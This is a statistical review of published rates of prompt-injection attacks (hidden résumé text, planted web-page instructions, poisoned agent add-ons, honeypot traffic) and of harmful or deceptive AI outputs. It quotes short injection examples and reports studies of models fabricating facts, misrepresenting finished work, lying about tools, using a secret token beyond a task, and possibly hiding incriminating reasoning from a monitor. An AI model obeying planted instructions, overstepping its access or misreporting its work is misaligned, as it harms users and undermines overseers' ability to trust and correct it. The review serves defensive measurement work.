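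OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. A higher score means a more severe flaw, but going from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as going from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore advises against averaging scores across findings. For example, flaws scored 2.0 and 9.8 average 5.9, which falls in the Medium band even though neither flaw does. OWASP also tells assessors to treat flaws in the same band as equally urgent, even if their scores differ.

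The warning also applies to the formula. An assessor adds up ten ordinal ratings, multiplies the sum by 10 minus an ordinal score, and multiplies the result by a factor that OWASP chose by consensus. Every step treats the numbers as quantities. Weighted kappa has a milder form of the same weakness, because squaring the difference between ratings assumes that the levels are evenly spaced.

Severity bands can be inconsistent, both between scoring methods and within one. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of attacks on LLM systems, scored several attacks with both CVSS 3.1 and the older OWASP Risk Rating, which combines likelihood and impact, each rated from 0 to 9. One attack was Medium under CVSS but Low under OWASP. Under OWASP, an attack with an overall score of 33.1 was Medium, while another with 32.1 was High. This happened because the band comes from a grid of likelihood and impact,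 not from the overall score. The first attack was rated 5.8 on both, which gives Medium. The second had a lower likelihood, but its impact of 6.8 was enough to make it High.

AIVSS scores also fall into few severity bands. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the initial CVSS scores are three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. Only one pair changes places, although OWASP expects the uplift to reorder findings substantially. Teams that follow the advice to ignore decimals would have seven findings tied for first place. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, so scores in a typical backlog might spread out more.

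Incident levels pose the same problem, which is easier to overlook because the levels are small whole numbers. If each level is five times as harmful as the one below, one level 4 event does as much harm as 125 level 1 events, but averaging the levels gives it only four times the weight of one. The safest summary is a count of events at each level. To weight severity by frequency, the team has to choose and defend an explicit value for each level.

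### The case for a rough common scale

People who use these scales know about many of their faults, but a shared way to state severity still helps organisations decide what to fix first, even when they would disagree about the exact number. Before CVSS, according to IBM, security vendors and non-profit groups each had their own scoring procedures, many of them proprietary and incompatible, and teams at different organisations struggled to work together. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter for security practitioners, presents Anthropic's proposal as a sign that AI developers, like the people who manage software flaws, have concluded that they need a shared scale.

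EchoLeak partly supports this. Microsoft's and NVD's scores differed by 1.8 points, but both were at least High, so a company that prioritizes everything above 7 would have treated it the same way under either score. Ranking work requires much less precision than measuring harm. The argument fails when a score is near a boundary, or when most findings share the top band, as in OWASP's examples. It also doesn't justify using the scores to claim that an application has become 20% safer.

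OWASP is developing a companion method based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, the approach behind CISA's categories for EchoLeak. An assessor works through a decision tree of questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, to reach an action instead of a number. With a short tree, the support team might send any event that exposed another customer's data to the on-call engineer and leave a wrong tone for the weekly review. The team should record the answers as well as the decision so that it can rescore old events when the tree or scale changes.

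## Measured rates of attacks

Researchers have counted attacks on LLM applications by searching résumés, web pages and add-ons for agents, recording the requests that reach decoy servers, and classifying public incident records. Security vendors have also published figures from their customers' traffic. The résumé count is the closest to what the support team would want to know about its own assistant, because it covers documents that people actually submitted and because the researchers published enough of their audit for others to rework it.

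### Hidden text in résumés

Many employers use language models to sort job applications before a person reads them. The model receives text extracted from a PDF, so an applicant can add text that a human reader won't see, such as white letters on a white page. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used detectors to search for such text in 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment-software company. hireEZ took part in the research and now uses the detectors in its product.

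The researchers built two detectors on GPT-5. The first is a cascade. Rules flag text that is smaller than 4 points, close to the background colour or barely visible on the rendered page, and GPT-5 then classifies only the flagged excerpts by whether somebody hid them to influence the screening. In the second detector, GPT-5 compares images of the pages with the extracted text to identify text missing from the images. This took about 25 seconds and cost about 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with 1.4 seconds and 0.01 cents for the cascade, so the researchers used the cascade for the full count.

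| Dataset | Period | Résumés | Flagged | Rate | Flagged text with no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant matching | July 2024 to November 2025 | 83,277 | 993 | 1.19% | 90.5% |
| Applicant tracking | July 2019 to December 2025 | 113,405 | 1,037 | 0.91% | 95.7% |

In total, 2,030 résumés (1.03%) were flagged. Nobody knows how many of these attempts succeeded, because the data contain no hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live systems.

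### What the audit allows

Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on the applicant-matching dataset and got valid results from both for 62,029 résumés. They then read a sample from each group.

| Which detectors flagged it | Résumés | Read | Confirmed | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 | 517 |
| Cascade only | 276 | 100 | 60 | 166 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 | 41 |
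| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 | 0 to about 1,800 |

The three flagged groups contain about 724 true cases, or 1.2% of the résumés. The last row is much less certain because, by the rule of three, finding no cases in 100 résumés is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, or roughly 1,800 of 61,151. The audit is therefore compatible with an overall rate of anywhere from 1.2% to about 4%.

The researchers found no missed cases in a sample of 100 unflagged résumés and took this as a sign that missed cases are rare. They may be right, since the detectors work differently and an applicant would have to evade both. But 100 résumés are too few to establish this, and the cascade's sensitivity could still be anywhere from 27% to 94%. Finding none in about 1,800 unflagged résumés would have lowered the upper limit on missed cases to 100 and narrowed the range for the attack rate to between 1.2% and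 1.3%.

The paper's overall figure of 1% could be too high or too low, so it isn't quite the conservative lower bound the paper calls it. The cascade's precision was 86%, so about 280 of the 2,030 flagged résumés are probably false alarms, such as decorative text or fragments of a watermark. Removing them leaves about 0.9%, though the true rate could still be higher because of missed cases.

The audit leaves out a quarter of the applicant-matching résumés, mainly because the image comparison timed out on very long documents. It also includes none of the applicant-tracking résumés, so any figure for the cascade's precision on a résumé from 2019 is a guess. It also can't show whether the cascade makes more false alarms on some groups' résumés than on others', which could happen if the groups use different templates. The paper reports rates of 1.29% for applicants in Asia and 1.01% for those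 in North America, but it cautions against reading much into the difference, and employers should not use it to decide whose résumés to distrust.

### How general detectors performed

Zhang and colleagues also tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text.

| Detector | Hidden text found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7% | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5% | 45.5% |
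| DataSentinel | 87% | 0.9% |

Two of the detectors missed at least 93% of the cases. The third found most of them, but only by flagging more than 9,000 of the 10,000 résumés.

The test favoured the new detectors. All 100 positive cases were résumés that both new detectors had flagged and a person had confirmed, so neither detector could miss any of them. The other 9,900 were résumés that neither had flagged, so if a general detector had found an attack among them, the test would have counted it as a false alarm.

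The low detection rates also depend on what counts as an attack. PromptArmor and PromptGuard look for instructions, and about nine in ten of the flagged résumés in this dataset contained none. If the test cases had the same mix, only nine or ten of them included an instruction, and PromptArmor's seven correct flags may have covered most of those, though the paper doesn't break the results down this way. An employer who relied on either detector would still have missed nearly all the hidden text.

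### Are hidden keywords prompt injection?

Most of the applicants hid lists of skills, while others hid work experience, qualifications or requirements copied word for word from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues call this "data injection" and count it as a form of prompt injection, alongside hidden instructions such as "rate this candidate 10/10".

There is a reasonable case for this, because the applicant controls text that enters the prompt, hides it from people and hopes to change the result. If the model ranks the applicant higher because of the text, it has helped the applicant as much as an instruction would have. Comparing what a person can see with what the software extracts defends against both.

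One argument against counting hidden résumé keywords as attacks on LLMs is that the practice predates LLM screening. The applicant-tracking dataset contains examples from 2019, when screening software relied mainly on parsing and keyword search. The keywords also don't depend on the model confusing data with instructions. A model that never followed an instruction in a résumé could still treat a false claim of ten years of Python experience as true. Applicants may well also have some of the hidden skills.

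It is best to publish separate rates for hidden text of any kind and for hidden instructions. If 9.5% and 4.3% of the flagged résumés in the two datasets contained instructions, there were about 140 such résumés, or one in 1,400, compared with one in 97 for hidden text of any kind. An employer worried about unfair rankings needs the rate for all hidden text, while the support team, which worries about emails containing instructions to its assistant, would learn more from the rate for instructions.

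The instructions were mostly crude. About 60% combined several known tricks, and about 28% were simple requests such as "Hire Me". The researchers found none of the meaningless-looking strings that academic attacks produce by optimising text against a particular model. Applicants probably don't use them, although GPT-5 might have misclassified such strings as file-conversion errors.

### A falling rate and a rising count

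In the applicant-tracking dataset, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back into its earlier range, to 0.67%, in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes prevalence as having increased noticeably over the past one to two years. The applicant-matching rate also fell, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

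The rise from 0.7% to 1.2% in 2024 is probably real. If the résumés are spread evenly over the years, each half-year contains about 8,700, and chance alone would rarely produce a jump that large. False alarms are also an unlikely cause, because they made up only about 0.18% of the audited résumés and would have had to almost quadruple to explain the rise. Smaller changes are weaker evidence of a real shift. The applicant-matching rate varied between 0.8% and 1.6% from month to month, but with about 4,900 résumés a month, chance can move it by 0.3 points in either direction.

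Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection encouraged applicants to try it in 2024, and that fear of getting caught has since made them more careful. Both explanations are plausible, but the only evidence for either is the timing.

For the applicant-matching dataset, hireEZ knew the total number of résumés it received each month. Multiplying that total by the rate of flagged résumés gives a monthly count, which rose while the rate fell. For example, if the rate drops from 1.5% to 1.0% while applications double, the number of résumés with hidden text rises by a third. Reviewers can therefore have more cases to check even when a smaller share of applicants hide text. The researchers could not calculate a count for the applicant-tracking dataset because they didn't know its total volume.

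### Planted text on the web

Attackers can target other people's AI assistants by leaving instructions on web pages that the assistants may read. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for such text in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. A program first looked for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then judged the intent of each match and whether it was out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results.

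Most of the initial matches were harmless, because research papers, tutorials and security blogs quote injections to explain them. The remaining text included pranks, requests to add context to a summary, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. Text on one page was meant to send agents to another page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the reader's files, but judged them unsophisticated.

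The post's only measure of frequency is a 32% relative increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute rate, so the increase could be a rise from 25 cases to 33, which could easily be chance. The November count would need to be about 90 for a rise of this size to be distinguishable from chance, and higher still if one author had copied the same text onto many pages. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Google's conclusion that interest in these attacks is growing, though the conclusion may be correct.

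*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found prompt injections on about 8 web pages per million and 11 hosts (roughly, websites) per million. The researchers searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts, for 3,963 phrases. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. Both rates are minimums, because a search for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording, most other languages, and pages that show the instruction only to AI agents. The researchers did not audit pages without a match.

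Much of this text isn't an attack in the ordinary sense. About 81% of the injections were written by the owners of the sites they appeared on. In a larger set of 15,387 injections, which included results from two other search services, almost 8,900 were classified as attempts to disrupt the model, usually by telling it to produce nonsense. Over 4,000 were classified as attempts to protect personal data or copyright, and about 3,100 as attempts to identify bots. An injection could belong to more than one category. Only 13 were classified as attempts to extract secrets or system instructions.

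A few authors account for a large share of the injections. Four of the ten most common templates each appeared on a single host, and 54 templates covered 95% of the injections. Many injections also stay online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues found year-old copies of some affected pages, and 66% of those pages already contained an injection at that time. A monthly scan therefore finds mostly the same pages again, so its total measures all the planted text that exists rather than what attackers added that month.

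### From the web to an application

An injection on a web page becomes an attempt against an application only when the application opens that page and passes the injected text to a model. Of the 12,075 injections from Common Crawl, 5,408 were in HTTP headers, which are fields that a server sends before the page. An assistant that extracts only the page's text would not receive those injections.

The popularity of a poisoned page also affects how many attacks an application receives. A web scan counts the page once, but the application receives a thousand attempts if a thousand customers ask about it, and none if nobody opens it. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the most popular sites, although job listings and shopping sites had elevated rates even among these.

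They also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, by giving each model the page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in about 1.6% of the 5,200 trials. When the page was plain text, the rate was 3.9% across all models and 8% for small models. The rate was 0.2% with the raw server response, but a quarter of those trials produced errors, mainly because the input was too long. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that the models resisted the injections.

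If the support assistant opened 200,000 random web pages a month, it would encounter between one and two injected pages a month at a rate of 8 per million, and obey about one every three years at a compliance rate of 1.6%. But no application opens pages at random, and an assistant that reads product listings may encounter far more injections. An attacker who targets the company will also send an email instead of waiting for the assistant to visit a page.

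The rate of planted instructions depends heavily on the setting. Even excluding hidden keywords, they were almost 90 times as common per résumé as per web page. The ratio is rough because the detectors differ, but an applicant has an obvious reason to influence a particular reader, and most website owners don't. Neither rate is a good estimate for the support team's incoming email.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a search by the security vendor Forcepoint, published in the same week as Google's. Forcepoint found pages with instructions for agents that can make payments, including one with the full details of a PayPal transaction. Some templates appeared on several domains, which Forcepoint interprets as a sign of organised tooling. These examples show what some attackers want to achieve, but they don't measure how often attacks occur.

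### Add-ons for agents

Planted instructions can also reach an agent through software that its developers install. The security vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including agent skills and servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection or tool poisoning (hiding instructions in a tool's description) appeared in 22% of flagged MCP servers and 26% of flagged agent skills. Instructions to send data out appeared in 44% of the skills.

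Ox's 22% is a share of the MCP servers it flagged, so the corresponding share of all MCP servers depends on how many it flagged. That share would be 0.22% if Ox had flagged 1% of all servers, and 2.2% if it had flagged 10%. The published percentages describe what makes a component suspicious, not how likely a developer is to install a bad one. Installations would be a better unit, because a server does no harm until someone installs it. Ox also sells protection against this kind of risk and has an interest in the threat looking large.

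### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy that security researchers put on the internet to record who contacts it. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built one that imitates Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own computers. They ran four copies for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, and recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 network addresses.

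About 79% of the requests were only for the server's list of models or its software version. Another 56,063 were attempts to use a model, and more than half of these were arithmetic questions such as 7 times 8, probably sent to check whether a model was really there. Some visitors tried to read passwords and cloud credentials, run software that mines cryptocurrency, or create a model with instructions to ask users for bitcoin.

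The number of attacks on the model itself depends on how broadly one counts. Elzer and colleagues recorded 4,148 prompts about the model or the system behind it, 138 that tried to retrieve earlier messages and 19 that asked for toxic content, together 1.5% of all requests. But many of the first group were questions like "What model are you exactly?", which an honest user might ask. Without the first group, the share falls to 0.05%. They saw no indirect prompt injection, as expected for a decoy that had no documents to read.

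Their results also show that request counts can be unreliable. Two of the decoys gave fixed answers and two adapted their answers to the visitor. The fixed pair received more than twice as many requests as the adaptive pair (203,303 against 87,584) from almost the same number of addresses (1,799 against 1,859). A single address sent one decoy 63,690 requests, which is 22% of everything the researchers recorded. Counts also varied with location, and the busiest decoy, on a commercial cloud service, received almost eight times as many requests as the quietest, on a university network.

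This honeypot can estimate how much unwanted traffic an unprotected server receives, which was about 870 requests per decoy per day. Like any honeypot, it can't measure prevalence, because it has no genuine users whose requests would count towards the total. It also couldn't measure how often attacks succeed, because there was no real model behind it. *OllamaDrama* also cites HIVE-AI, an earlier honeypot that imitated five AI services and logged 16,682 requests in 20 days, or about 830 a day. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since traffic varied eightfold among the Ollama decoys. Neither figure applies directly to the support assistant, because customers reach it through the company's website rather than an open port.

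### Public incident records

OWASP's collection of 7,714 incident records is the largest of these attempts to count real cases, but it can't provide a rate. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) describes how the records affected the 2026 ranking. Lambros and Wilson both help lead the OWASP project, but their paper is not an official OWASP publication.

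Of the 6,639 usable records, 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities and only 342 from a database of AI harms. About 95% of the "incidents" are therefore reports of a weakness, which may have affected thousands of people or, like EchoLeak, nobody as far as anyone knows. The count also has no denominator, so it can't give a rate of attacks.

Three language models sorted the records into 20 categories. The precision of the labels varied widely between categories.

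| Category | Share of labels that were correct |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 93% |
| Supply chain | 93% |
| Bypassing safeguards through images, video or sound | 44% |
| Subverting safeguards through fine-tuning | 33% (from one check) |
| Exposure of hidden instructions | 31% |
| Weaknesses in vector databases and embeddings | 13% |

The classifier often confused neighbouring categories. For example, an attacker may extract an assistant's hidden instructions to write a better injection, and the record then fits two categories. Lambros and Wilson used a statistical model to adjust the counts for these errors. They say they raised the counts for low-precision categories, which is odd because wrong labels inflate a count and only missed cases justify raising it.

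After the adjustment, the best estimate places prompt injection 12th, but the 90% interval runs from 4th to 18th, so the records are compatible with a place in the top ten. Practitioners ranked it first. They ranked misinformation 13th, but it came second in the incident data. That second place depends heavily on the small set of AI-harm records, for which nobody measured precision. For 16 of the 20 categories, the model also used an assumed detection rate of about 1% for relevant harm records, so each one the classifier found counted as roughly a hundred.

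The human check relied on one person, also an author of the ranking, who labelled all 1,200 records in the reference set and overruled the language models on 553 of them. Lambros and Wilson attribute the changes to ambiguous categories and call for a second reviewer. Without one, readers cannot tell how many of the 553 changes another expert would have made. The precision for prompt injection looks solid enough to use the labelled records as examples, but the ranking is too uncertain to establish which risk is most common.

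### Vendors' telemetry

Security vendors monitor traffic for many customers, so they could publish the most useful attack rates. In 2024, Pillar Security released figures from more than 2,000 AI applications. SC Media reports that one in five jailbreak attempts succeeded, that attacks took an average of 42 seconds and five interactions, and that 90% of successful attacks leaked sensitive data.

These figures are out of date because the models, attackers and applications have all changed. Even in 2024, the success rate was hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it covered or how Pillar decided that an attempt had succeeded. If an attack takes five interactions, one success in five attacks could mean one success in 25 messages. Pillar also sells protection for AI applications, so it benefits when attacks look frequent and effective. Its figures may still be accurate, but a buyer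 should want an independent audit before relying on them.

Customer-service applications reportedly received the largest share of attacks, at 25%, but customer-support chatbots made up 57.6% of the applications. If the two categories match, the average support chatbot received only about a quarter as many attacks as the average application of another kind.

Companies that run LLM applications seem to publish few attack counts of their own. The résumé study comes close because hireEZ supplied the data, while Pinterest keeps its rates confidential. A company gains little by announcing that attackers got through, and a precise figure might help attackers. The support team will therefore have to measure its own rate, and can use the published rates mainly to check whether its methods would have worked elsewhere.

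| Source | Population | Unit | Detector | Audit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 196,682 résumés | Résumé | Layout rules, then GPT-5 | 385 read, including 100 unflagged | 1.03% flagged; 1.2% to 4% in the audited part |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web pages | Page | 3,963 phrases | Review of matches; no unflagged pages | At least 8 per million |
| Google | Common Crawl snapshots | Not stated | Phrases, then Gemini | Review of classified matches | 32% relative rise; no absolute rate |
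| Infosecurity Magazine, on Ox Security | 542,207 software components | Flagged component | Not stated | Not stated | 22% of flagged MCP servers; 26% of flagged skills |
| Elzer and colleagues | All traffic to four decoys | Request | None for the total; patterns for categories | Manual review of categories | About 870 per decoy per day; no prevalence |
| Lambros and Wilson | 6,639 public records | Record | Three language models | 1,200 records, one reviewer | No rate; injection ranked 12th (4th to 18th) |
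| SC Media, on Pillar Security | Over 2,000 applications in 2024 | Jailbreak attempt | Vendor's own | Not stated | 20% of attempts succeeded |

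## Measured rates of errors and harmful outputs

The most detailed published rates of errors and harmful outputs come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make models and also run the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude.ai. Their figures measure two things that are easy to confuse: how often users are in a risky situation, such as telling a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide, and how often the chatbot replies badly. If 500 customers a month tell the support assistant that they feel hopeless and it answers 10 of them badly, the first count is 500 and the second is 10.

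### Signs of crisis on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users showed three kinds of warning sign in October 2025 and how much an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that did not meet the company's guidelines.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in substandard replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
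| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

The first two columns of figures show rates of risky situations, and the last covers bad responses. The categories overlap because one person can show several signs.

The per-user figure, 0.15%, is three times the per-message figure, 0.05%. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week. If the average user sends 20 messages a week (an invented number), that makes 16 billion messages, of which 0.05%, or 8 million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts. A newspaper could therefore report the same row of the table as one in 667 users, one in 2,000 messages, 1.2 million people or 8 million messages.

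Converting between the per-message and per-user rates requires knowing how the messages are distributed among users. If messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent were spread at random, about 1% of users would send at least one in a week, almost seven times the share that OpenAI reported. Part of the gap exists because the per-user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the per-message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. A small number of people returning to the subject repeatedly would also produce a gap.

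OpenAI published no confidence intervals for these estimates and warned that the estimates may change materially. It also acknowledged the base-rate problem. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught every such message and also wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the others would report about twice the true rate. OpenAI didn't publish its detector's sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't tell whether the reported rates are too high or too low.

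### How often the replies fell short

The 65% to 80% reductions are reported without starting rates. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. At the hypothetical message count above, the first would leave 280,000 bad replies a week to people showing signs of suicidal thoughts, and the second would leave 28,000.

OpenAI published absolute scores on test conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. On the mental-health test, the share of replies that complied with its guidelines rose from 27% to 92%. Failures therefore fell by 89% on the test, compared with an estimated 65% in real traffic. The corresponding falls were 94% and about 80% for emotional reliance, and 61% and 65% for suicide and self-harm. The tests roughly indicated the direction of change but were a poor guide to its size.

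Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 replies to difficult prompts and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this agreement "fair", which is reasonable, since it corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 if about half the replies were undesirable.

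Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applied the 92% score to users "showing signs of psychosis, mania, and other severe symptoms", but the score comes from difficult test cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the tests around cases its models were handling badly, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

City AM's *ChatGPT* converted the per-user rates into "millions of people potentially exposed to serious mental health challenges during AI conversations". The three groups total just under 3 million people a week, or fewer after removing overlaps, so "millions" is a fair count of people in risky situations. The published figures can't be used to work out how many people ChatGPT replied to badly.

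Models can break policy far more often on hard tests than in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives both rates for the company's harassment policy. The model broke the policy in 17.8% of replies to difficult prompts, and potentially did so in an estimated 0.056% of turns in a sample representative of ChatGPT traffic. The first rate is about 320 times the second. The second doesn't account for safeguards other than the model's own training, so OpenAI expected the rate in production to be lower still.

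### Dividing one published rate by another

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports absolute rates of bad replies in real traffic. The researchers used a GPT-5 model to grade replies that ChatGPT users had received from GPT-5.4 Thinking. Dividing these rates by the October rates of risky situations may not show how often such situations go wrong.

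| Topic | Risky messages per 100,000 (October 2025) | Bad replies per 100,000 (GPT-5.4) | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 30 | 32.1 | 107% |
| Psychosis, mania and mental health | 10 | 5.2 | 52% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 50 | 3.7 | 7% |

The 107% is impossible if the two columns describe the same conversations, because the number of replies that went wrong can't exceed the number of risky situations. The columns differ in date, model, definitions and the traffic they cover, so the 52% and 7% are no more reliable than the 107%. To measure how often risky situations go wrong, an operator has to grade the replies in the conversations it identified as risky.

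Some of the counts are also small. The self-harm rate is based on only about 26 cases in a sample of about 700,000 replies, so given chance alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. Emotional reliance is common enough for a clearer comparison between models. Williams and colleagues measured 12.6 bad replies per 100,000 for the earlier GPT-5.2 and 32.1 for GPT-5.4, so the 80% improvement announced in October 2025 cannot be assumed to hold for later models.

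### Factual errors

A factual-error rate depends on whether it is calculated over claims or whole replies. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing the original GPT-5 models with their predecessors, gives both rates.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Replies with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
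| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

For GPT-5 Thinking, these figures imply about one incorrect claim for every three replies, but fewer than one reply in 20 contained a major error. Most of the incorrect claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few replies. The reply-level rate therefore depends heavily on which errors the grader counts as major, and a different grader could easily classify them differently.

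Error rates per claim and per reply can suggest different amounts of progress. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per reply, so each reply had more chances to contain an error. A company that has to correct every faulty reply would therefore barely notice the improvement, although a customer who needs one fact would benefit.

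OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also evaluates factual errors on conversations that users had flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns against reading the absolute rates as production rates, because the sample consists of cases especially likely to produce errors. The older GPT-5 percentages are also a poor estimate of the current production rate, since both the models and the traffic have changed.

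### Deception

Williams and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT gives several kinds of reply that mislead the user about facts or about the model's own work. The rates are per 100,000 replies in real traffic.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting whether work is complete | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 246.8 |
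| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |

Together, these four behaviours affected at most about 1% of GPT-5.4's replies, or fewer if some replies showed more than one. The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between the models, while the two middle rates barely changed, so a single "deception rate" would not have shown which behaviour was the problem.

The 0.32% rate for fabricated facts is much lower than the 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies that contained a major incorrect claim. The models differ, but the different definitions probably explain more of the gap. Williams and colleagues class fabrication as misaligned behaviour, and their grader could read the model's private reasoning, so a model that repeated a mistake from a web page, with no sign of deception in its reasoning, might not count. A customer who gets the wrong refund period from the support assistant is equally misinformed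 whether the assistant fabricated it or repeated a mistake, so the team would need the broader measure.

Protecting users' privacy can also distort the measurement. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4, but suspected that its software for removing personal information had caused some false positives. For example, if the software deletes a name from the user's message, a grader could mistake the same name in the reply for a fabrication. OpenAI thought this might affect the two models differently, which would make the comparison between them unreliable.

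A single rate for each model also hides changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the system instructions and other adjustments after release may have caused some of this variation.

### Coding agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI's employees use its coding agent, Codex, on the company's software. To estimate how GPT-6 Astra would behave there, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo it. Another language model simulated the tools so neither model could damage real systems. A monitor rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4.

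| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 or above | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In one example, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. For Astra, low-severity flags, which include overstating confidence or success, were over 200 times as common as severity 3 flags. The "misalignment rate" from this test could therefore be reported as 14% or 0.06%, depending on which severities are counted.

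The fall from 73 to 34 is too large to plausibly be due to chance. However, Astra's misbehaviour may have been harder for the monitor to detect. OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and according to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The gap was similar after excluding tasks where either model showed such awareness, with about 57% fewer severity 3 flags for Astra, but this exclusion doesn't account for incriminating information that Astra may have left out of its reasoning.

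The results are not comparable with those for earlier models. In April, OpenAI reported a severity 3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, less than a tenth of Sol's rate in September. Between the two reports, OpenAI went from tracking 6 categories to 11, and the underlying tasks also changed, so the apparent increase may have little to do with the models.

Unusually, the April card gives the monitor's sensitivity. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled severity 3, the monitor assigned at least that level 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so 69% of the time. Staff mainly review transcripts that the monitor has already rated 3 or 4, so the labelled set may contain few of the cases it tends to miss, and 97.6% may be too high. When OpenAI removed the monitor's description of each category in turn, the monitor rated fewer than half of the severity 3 cases at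 that level, although it rated 95% of them at least 2. A team that investigates only the highest level would therefore miss many new kinds of failure.

### Disempowerment on Claude.ai

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for interactions with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could distort a user's beliefs, lead a user to adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or result in actions that conflicted with the user's values.

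A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. For distorted beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion or providing fabricated information is severe.

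| Measure | What it describes | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability | The user's situation | About one in 300 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | Claude's replies | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | The outcome | 0.048% (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%) |
| Signs that a user had taken actions against their values | The outcome | 0.018% (95% interval 0.016% to 0.021%) |

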